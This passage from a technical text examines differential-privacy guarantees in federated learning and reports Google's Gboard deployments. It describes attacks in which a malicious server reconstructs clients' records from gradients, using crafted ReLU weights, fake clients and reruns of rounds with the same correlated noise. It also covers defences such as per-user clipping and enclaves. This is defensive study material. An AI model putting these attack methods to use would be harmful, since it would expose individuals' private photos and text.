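A correctly calculated ε limits what others can learn from a given release about one unit, such as a photograph or a person, over a stated number of rounds. A gradient attack can fall outside this guarantee if the attacker has an update from before noise was added, combines evidence from 20 photographs of the same face when the unit is one photograph, or collects releases from more rounds than ε accounts for.

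### Who sees the update before the noise

In central differential privacy, clients send their updates to the server, which clips them and adds one draw of noise to the sum. The guarantee covers the noisy sum and every model computed from it, but not the individual updates the server receives. An honest-but-curious server could run the attack by Meng and colleagues on each client's raw update. Secure aggregation would hide the individual updates, but a server that adds the noise afterwards would still receive the exact sum.

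In local differential privacy, each client clips its own update and adds the full noise, with standard deviation σC, before sending it. For that round, the guarantee against anyone who obtains the update is μ = 1/σ, and the resulting bound γ on their success holds whatever denoiser they use.

Distributed differential privacy is a compromise in which each of n clients adds noise with a standard deviation of only σC/√n, and secure aggregation reveals only the sum of their updates, where the combined noise has a standard deviation of σC. *The Distributed Discrete Gaussian Mechanism for Federated Learning with Secure Aggregation* (Kairouz, Liu and Steinke, 2021) shows how to do this in practice. Secure aggregation adds whole numbers that wrap around at a fixed maximum, so ordinary Gaussian noise, which is continuous, can't be used directly. Each client therefore clips its update, rotates it at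 random so that no coordinate is large, rounds it to whole numbers and adds noise from a discrete Gaussian distribution. Rounding can lengthen the update slightly, and the privacy calculation allows for that.

The table compares the three arrangements for 1,000 clients and σ = 4.84.

| Who adds the noise | μ for someone who holds one client's update | Noise in the mean, per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
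| The server, once, to the sum | No limit | 0.0048C |
| Each client, in full | 0.21 | 0.153C |
| Each client, one share | 6.5 | 0.0048C |

If each of 1,000 clients adds the full noise, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 4.84C · √1,000 = 153C, and the noise in the mean has a standard deviation of 0.153C. A single draw added to the sum gives the mean a standard deviation of 4.84C/1,000 = 0.0048C, about 32 times less. With full noise at each client, it would take a million clients to make the mean as accurate as a central server makes it with 1,000. This is why few developers choose local noise, although it's the only one of the three arrangements that protects a client's update by itself. Kairouz and colleagues found that distributed noise nearly matched the accuracy of central noise with 16 bits per value.

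The μ of 6.5 in the last row corresponds to an ε of about 48 at δ = 10⁻⁵. If an attacker starts with a one-in-a-million chance and obtains one client's update, protected only by that client's share of the noise, the attack can succeed up to 96 per cent of the time, compared with up to 2.7 times in a million from the sum. So when a paper reports an attack on "differentially private" gradients, the stated ε means little without knowing whether the attacker had the sum or a single update. The formula with 2C/m reflects the same confusion, since it sets the noise for an average of m records.

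### One photograph or one person

DP-SGD as described so far clips the gradient of each record, so its guarantee covers one photograph. If a client has 20 photographs of the same woman, removing her from the training data removes 20 clipped gradients, which can shift the sum by up to 20C. By the triangle inequality, μ is then up to 20 times larger, a result known as group privacy. In the running example, μ for one round rises from 0.21 to 4.13, and ε rises from 0.75 to 25.5.

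The factor is 20 only if all the gradients point in the same direction. The table shows how the similarity of the gradients affects the attacker's attempt to identify her among a million equally likely people after one round.

| Gradients in the sum | Length of their sum, at most | μ | Success bound γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One photograph | C | 0.21 | 0.0003% |
| 20, all at right angles | 4.5C | 0.92 | 0.006% |
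| 20, with cosine similarities of 0.5 | 14.5C | 2.99 | 3.9% |
| 20, all in the same direction | 20C | 4.13 | 27% |

Photographs of the same face with the same label are unlikely to have gradients at right angles to each other, so it makes sense to plan for the lower rows.

The attack by Li and colleagues recovered one representative face from the gradient of 30 photographs of the same person. The attacker searches for one image instead of 30, so the number of pixels to find does not grow with the batch. In each step, they make 30 randomly altered copies of the image, compute the copies' average gradient and compare it with the client's. Averaging over a batch usually protects its images by blending them, but this attack exploits features that all 30 photographs share, which remain in the average.

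Classifiers identified the right gender from the reconstructions for only 71 per cent of people and the right race for only 29 per cent, compared with 94 and 89 per cent from the real photographs. The experiment used a network with random weights and added no noise. It therefore did not measure how well noise would have worked. It does show that a person's appearance needs protecting, since someone can learn what a person looks like without reproducing any of their photographs.

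The remedy is to clip once per person. Under user-level privacy, the client computes one update from all its records, clips it to length C, and then adds noise or sends it for aggregation. Each person can then shift the sum by at most C, whether they have one photograph or 10,000. This also makes the signal weaker relative to the noise. If 50 people contribute 20 photographs each, the sum can have length up to 1,000C with clipping per photograph but at most 50C with clipping per person, for the same amount of noise.

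Even this guarantee covers the phone's owner, who isn't always the person in the picture. A woman who appears in photographs on five friends' phones can affect five updates, so under group privacy her μ can be up to five times as large. Cummings and colleagues list the privacy unit as a separate choice in their taxonomy of attacks (groups, individuals or single events), and an ε is hard to interpret without knowing which unit it applies to.

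### Every round the client takes part in

An attacker can keep every release, so the accounting must include every round that could have used the client's data. Rounds without the client add nothing to the privacy loss. With σ = 4.84, if a phone takes part in at most 3 of 5,000 rounds, μ is √3/4.84 = 0.36, compared with 14.6 if it takes part in all of them. Limiting participation is one of the easiest ways to strengthen a guarantee, provided someone enforces the limit.

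It matters even more for the method Google uses, differentially private follow-the-regularized-leader (DP-FTRL). Phones join when they are charging and on Wi-Fi, so the server can't get the privacy gain that comes from sampling them at random. DP-FTRL makes up for this by correlating the noise across rounds. Each round's noise partly cancels noise from earlier rounds, so less of it builds up in the model. Because the rounds are no longer independent, √T/σ doesn't apply. The guarantee depends instead on how many times a phone can take part and how many rounds separate its contributions.

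*Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) compares Google's older training system with a newer one, using an English keyboard model trained for 5,000 rounds. In the older system, a phone could take part up to 8 times, at least 561 rounds apart. The newer system collects the data before scheduling it, so a phone takes part at most 3 times, at least 1,822 rounds apart. For the same guarantee, the older schedule needs a noise multiplier of 9.54 and the newer one 5.16.

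The privacy accounting usually covers only one training run. A German phone, for example, might contribute to two of the keyboard models that Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) describe in *Federated Learning of Gboard Language Models with Differential Privacy*, one that predicts the next word and one that re-ranks suggestions. Google reports these guarantees as ρ, which for Gaussian noise is μ²/2, the same quantity as the limit on leaked nats. The values of ρ for separate runs add up, so 0.48 and 0.89 make 1.37. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, ε is about 11.5 for both models together and 9.0 for the model with ρ = 0.89 alone. Xu and colleagues also state that their figures exclude the privacy loss from tuning the training settings and choosing the final version.

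### A server that alters the model

A malicious server can send clients any weights, including ones designed to make the gradient leak the clients' data. *No More Guessing* (Diana, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents the strongest recent example, an attack on networks whose first layer is fully connected and followed by a ReLU. A ReLU passes positive scores on and replaces negative ones with zero. A record that gives a neuron a negative score therefore contributes nothing to that neuron's gradient, so each neuron's gradient contains only the records on one side of a boundary.

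The server gives every neuron in the layer the same weights but a different bias, so their boundaries are parallel. It also sets the later layers so that each neuron has a known effect on the output. After correcting for that effect, the server subtracts the gradients of two neighbouring neurons, which cancels the contribution of every record outside the slice between their boundaries. If only one record remains, dividing the weight part of the difference by the bias part gives that record exactly, as in the linear layer at the beginning.

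The attacking server still has to determine whether the slice held one record or a blend of several. In the next round, it cuts the slice into thinner ones and changes the last layer's weights, which changes how heavily each record counts. Some weighted sum of the thinner slices reproduces the previous round's blend if each holds at most one record, but no weighted sum does if two records are still together, apart from coincidences of probability zero. The server can therefore confirm that it has separated the records without seeing the original data.

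The attack recovered all 2,048 of a client's income records within 11 rounds. The best earlier attack needed 20 rounds, even when Diana and colleagues gave it information about the data that a real attacker wouldn't have. After four rounds, the earlier attack had produced nearly 1,000 correct records and about 430 false ones, and an attacker would have had no way to tell them apart.

The clients in these experiments added no noise, and Diana and colleagues leave tests against privacy mechanisms to future work, but the guarantee already limits how well an attack could do in such a test. If the client clips each record's gradient to C and adds noise with σ = 4.84 to the sum in each of the 11 rounds, μ is √11/4.84 = 0.69. An attacker who began with a one-in-a-million chance of recovering a given record can then succeed at most 24 times in a million, and one with a shortlist of ten can pick the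 right record at most 28 per cent of the time.

Altered weights don't change these numbers because the client clips the gradient to a length of at most C after computing it, and the noise stays the same. The server can point the gradient in a more revealing direction, as Schwethelm and colleagues did by making it equal to the image, but it can't make the clipped gradient longer than C. Takagi and Hasegawa (2025), in *Securing Private Federated Learning in a Malicious Setting*, proved this for DP-FTRL, where the attacker may choose the model's weights in every round, run rounds out of order and control some of the clients. The guarantee holds as long as something outside the attacker's control enforces the clipping, the noise and the participation limits. A client that accepts C and σ from the server without checking them doesn't meet that condition, since the server could set σ to zero.

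Other defences are less certain. *Gradient Inversion through Linear and Affine Subspace Constraints* (2026) notes that clients who inspect the model may catch a malicious server, but Diana and colleagues describe how to choose weights that look realistic. Secure aggregation doesn't stop these attacks either. *Cutting Through Privacy* (2025), which introduced the earlier attack, explains that the server could still recover the records from the average over enough rounds, though it might not learn whose they are. It concludes that local noise is the only robust defence known, although the noise reduces accuracy.

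### When the scheme trusts the server

If the server is supposed to add the noise, a malicious one can leave it out. Distributed noise can also fail against a malicious server, because it relies on the other clients adding their shares, and the server usually chooses those clients.

*Reconstructing Individual Data Points in Federated Learning Hardened with Differential Privacy* (Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2023) describes an attack that exploits this. The server fills a round with its own fake clients and one real target. The fake clients send zeros, so the securely aggregated sum is the target's update with a single share of noise. For 100 clients and σ = 4.84, the target's μ for that round rises from about 0.21 to 2.1, as much as 100 honest rounds would give. The attack doesn't break the cryptography. Fake clients are plausible in practice, since Google researchers once added 189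 of them to the keyboard's live training for a study.

In a test with 50 clients holding 20 images each, the server could isolate 87 per cent of the target's images when all the other clients were fake. This fell to 40 per cent with 10 real clients in the round, and to zero with 40. The altered weights made many neurons respond to the same image, so the server could average up to 70 noisy copies of it. However, the pictures in the paper were obtained with very light noise. With σ = 0.1, one round has a μ of 10 and an ε of 92 even if every client is honest. Boenisch and colleagues conclude that people should take part only if they trust the server or add enough noise themselves.

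Correlated noise creates another weakness. Takagi and Hasegawa describe a server that runs the same round twice with the same noise, once with the target among fake clients and once with only fake clients. The server subtracts one result from the other, which removes the noise and leaves the target's clipped update. The server could also pretend to have crashed and continue in secret, or falsify the record of who took part and select the same client more often than the privacy calculation allows.

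Their solution runs the sensitive steps in a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is a sealed part of a processor that can prove to outsiders which code it is running. Randomly chosen clients check each round's proof before the enclave releases anything. The server could still get a false proof past these clients, and the probability of this, about 10⁻⁸ in the paper's example, has to be added to δ.

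### Google's keyboard models

Gboard, Google's phone keyboard, has the best-documented guarantees of any federated system. It processes text, so its results are of limited use for photographs, but they show how a large operator decides what a guarantee covers. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (2023) dates the first production model with a formal guarantee, a Spanish next-word model with ρ = 0.81, to February 2022.

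The 2023 guarantees are for central differential privacy, and Xu and colleagues say they trust the provider to add the noise correctly. Two of the models also used secure aggregation, with Google adding noise to the sum. The unit of privacy is one device, including all the data on it. This covers a person with one phone, but someone with two participating devices needs group privacy. A timer on each phone limits how soon it can take part again. The table lists four of the next-word models, with μ calculated from ρ.

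| Model | Estimated devices | Most rounds per device | ρ | μ | ε at δ = 10⁻¹⁰ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese (Portugal) | 0.8 million | 8 | 1.86 | 1.93 | 13.7 |
| US English | 13 million | 7 | 1.31 | 1.62 | 11.2 |
| Spanish (Spain) | 4.2 million | 3 | 0.35 | 0.84 | 5.4 |
| US English, secure aggregation | 15 million | 2 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 4.5 |

An attacker with a shortlist of ten equally likely candidates for a phone's contents could pick the right one at most 28 per cent of the time against the last model and 74 per cent against the first. Both limits apply to someone who sees the noisy releases, but not to Google's server.

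In live tests, the private models were about as accurate as neural models trained without differential privacy. Users of the first US English model picked its suggestions 0.39 per cent less often, but its predictions matched the typed word 0.11 per cent more often. The Brazilian Portuguese and Indian English models did slightly better than their non-private versions on both measures.

These models had advantages that most federated projects lack. Google first trained them on public web text, which in one test saved about 1,000 rounds, and each round used 6,500 phones. In trials, 500 phones with a noise multiplier of 0.54 gave about the same accuracy as 6,500 phones with a multiplier of 7, because the noise per phone was the same. An operator with enough participants can therefore use more computing time to get a much stronger guarantee at about the same accuracy. With a population of about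 a million, though, a phone's turns can be at most 153 rounds apart, so it might have to take part about 20 times in 3,000 rounds. For a group of hospitals, the loss of accuracy is likely to be closer to that in the medical imaging experiments.

The system Daly and colleagues describe changes who has to be trusted. Phones encrypt their training data and upload it, and enclaves on Google's servers decrypt it, train the model and add the noise. A phone releases its data only to programs listed in a public log, so outsiders can check how the noise is added. The design also guards against rerunning the rounds that led to a released model, which would give the operator a second noisy version of the same release. If training crashes in round 206 after releasing a model in round 200, the enclave will not restart from anything before round 200.

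An English model from this system had ρ = 0.215, compared with 0.641 for the model in production. At δ = 10⁻¹⁰, these values correspond to an ε of about 4.1 and 7.5. In a live test with 3.5 million devices in each group, typing speed and the share of words that users corrected stayed the same. Training took three weeks instead of two months. The largest model so far has 10 million weights, which is small by current standards.

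Google's operators never see an individual gradient in this system, so they have nothing to invert. The uploads are now protected by the enclaves, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current enclaves have known weaknesses. An attacker who broke into one wouldn't need gradient inversion, because the enclave holds the training data itself.
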